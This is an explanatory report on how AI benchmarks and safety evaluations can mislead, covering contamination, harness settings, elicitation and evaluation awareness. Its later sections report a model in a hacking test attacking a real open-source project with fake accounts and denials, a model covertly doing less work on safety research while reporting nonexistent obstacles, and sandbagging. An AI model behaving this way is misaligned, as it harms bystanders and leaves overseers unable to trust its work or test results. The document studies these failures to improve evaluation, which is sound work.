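Even together, the two rates are not enough to judge how a model responds to someone in crisis. A good reply engages with the person, points to human help and withholds details of methods, so it is neither a refusal nor simple compliance. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers who apply for its grants, advises scoring such elements separately as pass or fail. It also calls for cases of different severity and for clinical experts to help decide what counts as a pass.

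A test of single messages can miss harm that builds up over a conversation. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an example from the November post in which a user presents a romance scam as an effort to find a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question may look harmless, but the whole conversation reveals an intention to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has a second AI model play the user and respond to each answer, and the tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate. This standard is stricter, so a conversation failure rate is not comparable with a single-message failure rate. A model with an independent 2% chance of a bad reply at each of five turns would fail about 10% of conversations.

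The rest of the post's advice begins with defining what a test is for before running it, checking AI graders against human experts, and reporting statistical uncertainty. Anthropic also tells testers to distinguish observing how a model behaves from showing that a particular change caused the behaviour. Because some tests run with the usual safeguards off, it recommends isolated test environments and live monitoring. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many tests that give models internet access.

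The grant guidance suggests at least 1,000 items for simple tests and 100 for complex conversations. With 100 independent conversations, a pass rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, which is too wide to detect small improvements. The guidance also recommends testing a product in the form people use, and not drawing conclusions about a consumer chatbot from tests on the developer interface. Anthropic runs its tests on suicide and self-harm without Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives the model) to see the model's underlying tendencies. This is a reasonable way to study the model, but the results do not directly show how the app behaves.

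### Safety scores that track general ability

More capable models can get better safety scores without any new work on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, named their study after the practice of presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and maths:

$$\text{capability score of model } i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

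$B$ is a table of the models' benchmark results, rescaled so that each benchmark has the same average and spread. $PC_1$, the first principal component, is the set of weights that makes the models' combined scores differ as much as possible. The combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. Ren and colleagues then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by combined score, on a scale where 100% is the same order, 0% is no relationship and −100% is the reverse order.

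Two tests that developers used to measure "alignment", meaning how well a model does what people want, correlated strongly with a combined capability score. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, where AI graders mark conversations, and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote for the better of two answers. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Comparing these figures slightly exaggerates the overlap between the alignment tests and capability, because a combined score is less noisy than a single benchmark and so tends to correlate more strongly with other tests.

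If scores on a safety test correlate strongly with capability, a better score from a larger model is weak evidence that the developer's safety work achieved anything. The correlation does not prove that the test is worthless, since more capable models may really cause fewer accidents, and developers with more money may spend more on both training and safety. A low correlation does not show that a test is good, because random scores would also have one.

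In a later study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks that measure the same quality should rank models similarly, and more similarly than benchmarks that measure different qualities. But safety benchmarks with the same label often produced only weakly related rankings. Among capability benchmarks, the rankings from a "reasoning" test were often as similar to those from a "knowledge" test as to those from another reasoning test. In some cases, a shared format, such as multiple choice, affected how similar the rankings were more than a shared subject did.

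Weak agreement between two tests of "bias" might mean that one is faulty, or that they define bias in different but equally reasonable ways. Either way, a good result on one gives little reason to expect a good result on the other.

The bias benchmark BBQ asks questions about people from different social groups, such as whether the older or the younger man was forgetful. Sometimes the text contains the answer, and sometimes the correct reply is that the answer can't be known. A model can therefore lose points because it is prejudiced or because it misreads the text. Desai and colleagues found that rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so a buyer who is worried about bias may have no relevant evidence.

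Some safety tests measure more than capability, though perhaps only in a narrow area. AgentHarm tests whether AI agents carry out harmful requests. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, compared it with other tests after adjusting for models' scores on two knowledge benchmarks. AgentHarm results had a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, but only 0.13 with a measure of misaligned behaviour. The jailbreak test overlaps heavily with AgentHarm, which helps explain the higher correlation. The audit included only about 20 models, so the lower correlation does not rule out a meaningful relationship.

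### Leaked items, faulty answer keys and unreliable graders

A well-chosen task can still produce a misleading score. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, usually makes the score too high. A hospital or software company would then overestimate the model's usefulness, while a government office might raise a false alarm about a dangerous ability. On a safety test, a model may give the approved answer to a question it was trained on and a harmful answer to a new one.

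Developers can contaminate a test without copying it. Bean and colleagues point out that when many teams try to improve on the same benchmark, they gradually select methods that suit it. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that some dependence between a model and its test can make the score's margin of error much wider, though it does not always make the score useless. Private or newly written items help, as does comparing scores on old items with scores on new ones of similar difficulty.

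Wrong answer keys and over-strict tests usually make scores too low. If 8% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 92%. This problem grows as models improve, because a larger share of their apparent mistakes are mistakes in the test. In ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained*, Florian Brand, a research engineer, says that the experts who write the hardest questions are sometimes slightly wrong, and that models now catch their errors. Lenient tests make scores too high, because they accept solutions that don't work. For a dangerous capability, an over-strict test is the greater worry, since it could make a model look safer than it is.

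The AI grader errors described in the previous section often follow a pattern, and they can push a score in either direction. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warnings that AI graders may favour long answers or models from their own developer. They may also pass a response that contains harmful information because it includes a warning. Such a grader would overrate wordy models and make dangerous ones look too safe.

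Anthropic advises using a different model as the grader, comparing its marks with those of human experts, and publishing the rate of agreement. But if 50 of 1,000 replies are harmful, a grader that passes every reply will still agree with the experts 95% of the time, so readers also need to know what share of the harmful replies the grader caught.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems used in the repeated-run experiments described earlier, had both leaked problems and over-strict tests. Each problem is a real bug report from one of 12 public Python projects. The model sees the report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and has to write a fix. Hidden automated tests then check whether the fix works without breaking anything else.

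OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad items from the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. The benchmark became a standard part of model announcements. Then progress slowed, and the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

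OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on February 23, describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

| Flaw | Share of audited problems | Example |
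|---|---|---|
| The tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | A test requires a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentions |
| The tests check for work that the problem does not ask for | 18.8% | The original fix dealt with three faults, but the problem describes only one |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% applies only to problems that were difficult for o3. That is 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that failed all 82 and solved the rest would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best result at the time.

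GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the setting from the release notes of a later version of the software.

To look for more evidence of memorisation, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the text for some problems. Gemini did so for one problem from only the problem's ID number.

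The two faults do not simply cancel out, because an over-strict test rejects a good programmer who has never seen the problem and accepts a model that remembers the required function name. Those 31 problems account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain in the best score. Some of the 31 may have had other explanations, and OpenAI did not estimate how many points each model gained from memory. But with leaks and flaws on this scale, a lead of a few points on the benchmark was no longer good evidence of better programming.

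OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same search found fewer and milder signs of contamination and no model reproduced a complete fix. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Neither problem concerns whether code that passes such tests is good enough to use in real work.

### When an imperfect test can still rank models

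No test is a perfect measure, and a buyer often only needs to know which of two models is better. A simple equation shows when a flawed test can answer that:

$$\text{score} = a + b \times \text{ability} + e$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the same for every model, with $b$ above zero, and $e$ is an error specific to one model. If 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong, every model loses points in much the same way, so their ranking usually stays the same. Contamination affects $e$ because developers train on different material. If two models would score 70% and 66% on fresh items, but leaked answers add 2 points to the first and 8 to the second, they score 72% and 74%, and the buyer picks the weaker one.

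A behaviour test can be wrong about how often models misbehave and still help rank them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. The test therefore overestimated how often they would misbehave. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. OpenAI describes this as a tendency, so the better-scoring of two models may not always do better in real use.

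A flawed test is most useful for ranking models when they are far apart, none has a special advantage on the test, and the scores are not close to the maximum. The gap between models has to be larger than both the chance variation and the likely differences in $e$. A test that correctly ranks 50 models of very different sizes can fail to separate the top three, which are usually the ones a buyer is considering. And if the test measures the wrong quality, as BBQ accuracy may do for bias, even a very reliable ranking may not show which model is better on the intended quality.

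## How test conditions change what a model shows

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, lists the model at 100% on its leaderboard, *Results*, for a run that used a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model scored 70.3%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Neither score is a mistake, but a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge the model.

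### How two settings changed the ARC-AGI-3 scores

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions. They have to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and reach that goal in few actions. Memory matters a great deal because a player who forgets what the last ten moves revealed has to start again.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its GPT-5.6 Sol model had scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on "compaction", which summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the benchmark's public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth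 as much text. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products.

ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach, without settings specific to any provider, so that comparisons are fair, as The Decoder reported. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize ran it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

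| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort moved the score by 45 points in the standard harness but only 3 in the adapted harness. A company that saw only the standard harness results would conclude that it should pay for maximum reasoning, but doing so would gain it almost nothing on these games if it used OpenAI's memory features. The adapted harness was also cheaper. The run at maximum effort cost $17,332, compared with $26,098 in the standard harness.

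Comparisons over time are misleading if the harness changes along with the model. The leaderboard shows 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July and 99.95% for GPT-6 in September in the same column, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. GPT-6 scored 62.7% in the standard harness, so the gain on the same harness was 55 points, not 92. From September to November, the adapted score understated the improvement because it had almost no room left to rise, while the standard score rose by nearly 8 points.

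The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help from OpenAI's settings and still scored only 38.3% on the public games, so most of the later result must come from a better model. ARC Prize uses one harness to compare models through the same minimal interface and the other to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. A company that plans to run Astra through OpenAI's own tools should look at the adapted score. A company building software to work with any provider's model will probably get results closer to the standard score, unless it builds a good memory system itself.

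### Token limits, answer extraction and serving software

Much less visible settings can move a score even further. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test set and changed only the maximum length of its answers, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model scored 93.18% with a limit of 1,024 tokens but 0.08% with a limit of 8, because it almost never reached an answer within the shorter limit.

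The intermediate scores are more likely to mislead than the first because they are believable. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 51.55%, a plausible result for a mediocre model, but the limit had cut off 59.2% of its answers. When Verma turned on the model's reasoning mode and kept the same limit, accuracy fell to 8.4% because the model used all its tokens on reasoning and wrote no answer. A reader who saw only these two scores would think that reasoning made the model worse at maths.

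Scoring software has to find the final answer in a model's text, and the score can depend on the rule it uses. Verma scored the same saved outputs with three extraction rules. Taking the last number gave 90.37%, taking the number after a set marker gave 87.87%, and a looser search for phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%.

Results also depend on the inference engine, the program that runs the model. Verma cites a 2026 survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 points across five engines. The jailbreak success rate varied by 8.9 points on identical weights. An organisation that runs an open model on its own servers therefore cannot assume that it will get the published safety results.

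These effects were measured on particular open models, and their sizes won't carry over to a large commercial model, but the same checks apply. Verma advises testers to report the length limit, how long the answers were, what share of them hit the limit, and what made the model stop. If many answers hit the limit, the score depends partly on where the limit was set.

### The tested system and the system people use

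The tested model may also differ from the one on sale. Developers often give outside testers an early version so that the results arrive before release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants. The team found no confirmed sabotage, but the snapshot frequently refused to engage with safety research. Further training before release could have affected either result, so a buyer would need to know what the developer changed after the test.

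The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately removed safeguards in the July 2026 cybersecurity tests that led to the incident described below. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains that both models had open internet access and ran without their developers' cyber filters because AISI wanted to measure raw capability. Neither model reaches the public in that form, so the results are better evidence of what might happen if the filters failed than of how the filtered product behaves.

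The same model can behave differently depending on how people access it. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven chatbots tested on questions about voting logistics. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports that 14% of the answers were wrong or outdated. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the web interface.

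Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, and it matches the company's own advice to researchers not to judge a consumer chatbot by its developer interface. But the nonprofit replied that the web results were comparable, and if they were, the missing safeguards cannot explain most of the errors. The best way to settle the matter would be to ask the same questions through both interfaces on the same days and publish the two error rates separately. The disputed results are still the relevant ones for a company that wants to build a voter-information service on the developer interface. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, so the chatbot's October figure may already be out of date.

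### Elicitation

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. They can give it better tools, write better instructions, allow more reasoning and more attempts, or use a version that doesn't refuse. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, testers try to measure the full extent of a model's abilities before release. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

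A score from a fair test is a lower bound on a model's ability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after the test is over. The effect can be large. On ARC-AGI-3, even OpenAI was puzzled by its own model's low scores until it looked at the harness, and using two existing settings then nearly tripled the result. If the puzzles had tested hacking skill, the first score would have been badly misleading. When a test is unfair, because answers leaked or the grader was lenient, the score can instead be higher than the model's real ability.

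The number of attempts has a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at a particular cyberattack in 5% of independent attempts, which is the rate testers would report if they allowed a single attempt. An attacker who can try 20 times without getting caught has a 64% chance of at least one success, and one who can try 100 times has a 99% chance.

Weak elicitation makes a dangerous model look safer than it is, which is most serious when the score is close to a capability threshold. For someone buying a model to do useful work, the usual danger is a score that overstates what the model can do. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts is nearly useless to an office worker who needs the job done the first time, even if it scores 99% on a benchmark that counts the best of 100 attempts.

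High scores from extreme elicitation may also depend on skills or spending that the buyer doesn't have. ARC Prize tried GPT-6 Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, that let it write and run its own code. The model built map readers, search programs and planners for individual games. ARC Prize says these results describe the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no such tools. A buyer should ask for results at the settings and budget it expects to use. A government office concerned about misuse should ask for the best result anyone has obtained and how much effort it took.

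All this assumes that the model is not "sandbagging", OpenAI's term for a model's ability and tendency to perform very differently in safety or capability tests than under real conditions, in a way that undermines the tests. Under OpenAI's framework, testers can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without sandbagging.

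### How testers measure evaluation awareness

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI, 2026) distinguishes two beliefs that can bias a result in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things that it would not do to real people, so the test would overstate how often it misbehaves. A model that thinks someone is checking its conduct may behave better than usual, and the test would understate the problem.

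The researchers measured the model's awareness of being tested in two ways. First, they had another model search the tested model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes as it works) for signs of suspicion. They counted passages that raised the possibility of a simulation separately from passages that accepted that it was one. Second, after the run, they asked the tested model what it thought the test was for.

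Checking whether a model mentions being tested on its own can give a very different result from asking it directly. Anthropic's Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it stays within its limits) in only 2% of runs, but when asked, it named that purpose in 45% of its answers. It may have had suspicions that it didn't write down, or the question may have prompted the idea. Both methods rely on the model's own words, and neither can show whether awareness of a test changed its behavior. To measure that effect, testers need to vary how realistic a scenario looks while keeping the task the same.

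Models also suspect a simulation when there is none. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that this happened in 0.76% of its internal use of one model. A model's statement that "this is only a simulation" is therefore weak evidence that it would stop in real life.

Developers now report this problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as a limitation of its alignment results. To partly address this, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent, to estimate how the model would behave in real use. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more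 signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He expects future models in the series to be aware of every test unless OpenAI changes course. That is a guess about a trend, but it would be unwise to plan on evaluation awareness declining.

### AISI's replay of the July incident

In July 2026 AISI tested Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic supplies to selected cybersecurity customers, with a hacking exercise on a simulated company network. The Hacker News reports that in one run the model searched the open internet for anything connected to the exercise and found an unrelated software project whose name matched a keyword. Over 34 hours it tried to get malicious code into the project, used a second fake account to vouch for its own work, and denied it when a bystander warned that the code was malicious. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

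AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. They came from only 10 runs, and most came from one Mythos 5 agent. AISI did not present these counts as a comparison of the two models.

During the attack, Mythos 5 had called its targets "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether it would have stopped if it had understood that they were real people. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was using at the time and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. Next, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while another model simulated the results of its actions, or asked it directly about the situation. They ran 25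 continuations at each of nine levels of information, or 225 per model.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more than half the time that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would hurt someone. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The wording of the question affects how clear this gap between what the models said and what they did is. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in just three models.

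Mythos 5's arguments that it was in a simulation were often poor. The project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant, and the model took this as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although plenty of human programmers have such files. It also sometimes treated dates in 2026 as evidence of a fake world. Every argument the researchers classed as invalid supported the conclusion that would let the model finish its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded it, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training to check. In an assessment of similar incidents, Anthropic also found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in the company's own replay of the AISI incident, Mythos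 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

To see whether the behaviour extended beyond one incident, AISI also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a clearly stated target, and tested eight models on them:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tool results were fabricated | Main reason given for stopping short |
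|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Out of scope or harmful |
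| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work, so a more capable model with the same inclinations as GPT-5.5 might attack. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model wrote so much reasoning that it ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs.

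GPT-6 Astra's results are the hardest to interpret. AISI found that it attempted attacks over four times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it behaved better than Sol in OpenAI's Codex simulation. Astra usually stated that AISI's environment was fake and may have been less careful as a result, though its instructions prohibited these attacks even in a simulation. The tasks also differed, so the Codex results are more relevant to a company that wants a coding agent than to one that plans to use Astra for penetration testing.

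Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the improvement. The Järviniemi study also relies heavily on the models' written reasoning. It covers only hacking exercises with cyber filters off, so none of its percentages can be read as a rate for ordinary use.

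### Covert underperformance on safety research

A model can also distort a result by doing less work than it could. In August 2026, some OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was adding needless preconditions, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project to evaluate sabotage by models made no progress for days, then advanced quickly after the researcher switched models. OpenAI published its findings on November 4, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the experiment in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

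OpenAI made pairs of coding tasks that differed only in the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like AI safety research and the other like research to make AI more capable. Graders checked the work against a list of required items that the model could not see. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

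Open refusals explain little of the gap. Without them it was still 5 points, and it fell only to 4.7 when OpenAI also removed runs in which the model wrote that it meant to conceal its lack of help. When OpenAI removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt in the reasoning, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. This is consistent with the model having misgivings and quietly doing less, but doesn't prove it, because the remaining runs may have involved less troubling tasks. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which also suggests excessive caution.

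In OpenAI's records of staff using Codex, Astra explicitly decided to reduce its help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety tasks and 0.11% of ordinary capability tasks. These figures are probably undercounts. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that most of the suspicious sessions contained no obvious decision of this kind in the reasoning, and that its monitors did not flag them as misalignment.

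OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding its abilities in order to influence a release decision. This is only mildly reassuring, because the company admits in Astra's system card, as quoted by the AI news site Transformer, that it would probably fail to catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly. OpenAI also could not identify what caused the gap. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from graded attempts, and one of the graders used in that stage somewhat favoured covert underperformance in one test.

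The experiment means that a low score on a dangerous task may reflect reluctance rather than inability. A tester who presents a hacking task as a safety evaluation might see less capability than a criminal who presents it as routine maintenance. Testers can check for this by giving the model the same task under several descriptions and relying on the highest score. The experiment also shows that behaviour tests counting only refusals and harmful replies would miss a model that appears to help but quietly leaves out part of the work.

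### How far to discount a good behaviour score

Some simple arithmetic gives a starting point. If a model suspects a test in a share $a$ of runs, its overall failure rate is

$$r = a \times r_{\text{aware}} + (1 - a) \times r_{\text{unaware}}$$

Suppose a model fails in 5 of 500 runs, or 1%, and shows signs of suspecting a test in 400 of the 500. If it never fails when it is suspicious, all five failures come from the other 100 runs, so its failure rate when unaware is 5%, five times the headline rate. If the model had shown suspicion in all 500 runs, the test would give no direct evidence about its behaviour when unaware.

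Decision-makers should therefore ask for the failure rate in runs with no signs that the model suspected a test, and for the number of such runs. This only partly corrects the problem, because some models may be suspicious without writing it down, and the scenarios that raise no suspicion may also give the model less reason to misbehave.

Test conditions are less reason to doubt a bad result than a good one. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat unwanted behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation, since Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking a real person's project. The measured rate of the behaviour may be wrong, but the test still shows that the model is capable of it.

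A model's answers to questions about what it would or should do should count for less than its actions in a realistic task. Mythos 5 would have passed a written test on the version of the incident with 16 additions, but in the task itself it attacked every time. A company that plans to give an agent access to its systems should put little weight on such answers, however consistent they are.

Comparisons between models are least reliable when one of them recognises tests much more often. The fall from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0% for Opus 5.5 is far too large to be chance, and better training very likely contributed to it. But a model can also get the same score by being better at spotting tests, and such a model might still attack during a long job that looks like ordinary work. Until testers can distinguish it from a better-aligned model, the 0% is a reason to prefer Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5, but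 it doesn't justify giving Opus 5.5 unsupervised access to the open internet.

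## What averages, composite indices and rankings hide

Most buyers see test results as a single score per model, usually an average over many tasks or several benchmarks, or as a rank. Two models with the same average can suit very different jobs. A model's rank can also depend on choices that have nothing to do with the models.

### How weights change the order

Suppose Model A scores 90 on coding and 60 on medicine, while Model B scores 75 and 78. With equal weights, B ranks first, by 76.5 to 75. If coding counts for 70% and medicine for 30%, A ranks first, by 81 to 75.9. The order switches when the weight on coding passes about 55%. The weights determine how many points in medicine a point in coding is worth, and a software company and a hospital have good reason to choose different weights.

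An average also lets a high score in one area make up for a low score in another. A hospital that needs a score of at least 75 in medicine can't use Model A, however the scores are weighted, so it should apply that minimum before averaging.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, publishes a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in version 5.0.1, in four categories worth 25% each:

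| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long business projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA, workflows across office software (5%); GDP.pdf, questions about long documents (5%) |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0 (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (15%); CritPt, research-level physics (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience, factual questions (15%); HLE-Diamond, expert questions (10%) |

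The order of models in a composite index depends on how widely scores vary on each test, as well as on the stated weights. If models range from 20 to 80 on one test and from 88 to 92 on another, the first test will largely determine the ranking even when both count for half. A technical choice can set that range, as with AA-Briefcase, whose results are Elo ratings based on head-to-head comparisons. Artificial Analysis converts each rating to a test score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 5 points on the test and, at its 15% weight, 0.75 points on the index. Dividing by 1,000 would have doubled both figures without changing the weight in the table.

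Changing the tests in an index changes the scores even when the models stay the same. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index replaced three older tests in January 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June, and 50 in version 4.3 later in the year. A reader who compared those two scores without noticing the versions would think the model had got much worse.

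The order at the top can change too. On September 4, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.1 first and GPT-6 Astra second. Version 4.3 of its index then changed two tests worth 15% of the total, and both models scored 53.

Although Astra and Fable 5.1 tied, they differed widely on some measures. Astra led on Terminal-Bench 4.0 by 59.1% to 52.0%, while Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase. Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1. Astra scored 68.5% on AutomationBench-AA, which gives partial credit for unfinished workflows, but it completed every objective without breaking a rule in only 41.6% of workflows. The lower figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to hand over whole workflows.

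A buyer can try to solve the weighting problem by using an index for its own profession. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes several, with weights that reflect how often each kind of work occurs in a field. The healthcare index gives 25% of its weight to medical knowledge, 25% to AA-Briefcase, which consists of business projects, and 15% to AutomationBench-AA, whose tasks cover finance, HR, marketing, operations, sales and support. The methodology relates these to pharmacy workflows and patient support, but changing the weights can't add clinical tasks that the tests lack. The hospital choosing a triage model would learn from this index which models are good at office work and have some medical knowledge.

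### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) has no hand-set weights. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) explain how it puts models and benchmarks on one scale. The method resembles the statistical model that NIST used for individual items, but it works with whole benchmarks:

$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

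$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is its slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer program looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores.

This makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. If one group of models took an easy and a medium benchmark, and another took the medium and a hard one, the medium benchmark links the two groups. The 2025 data set had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

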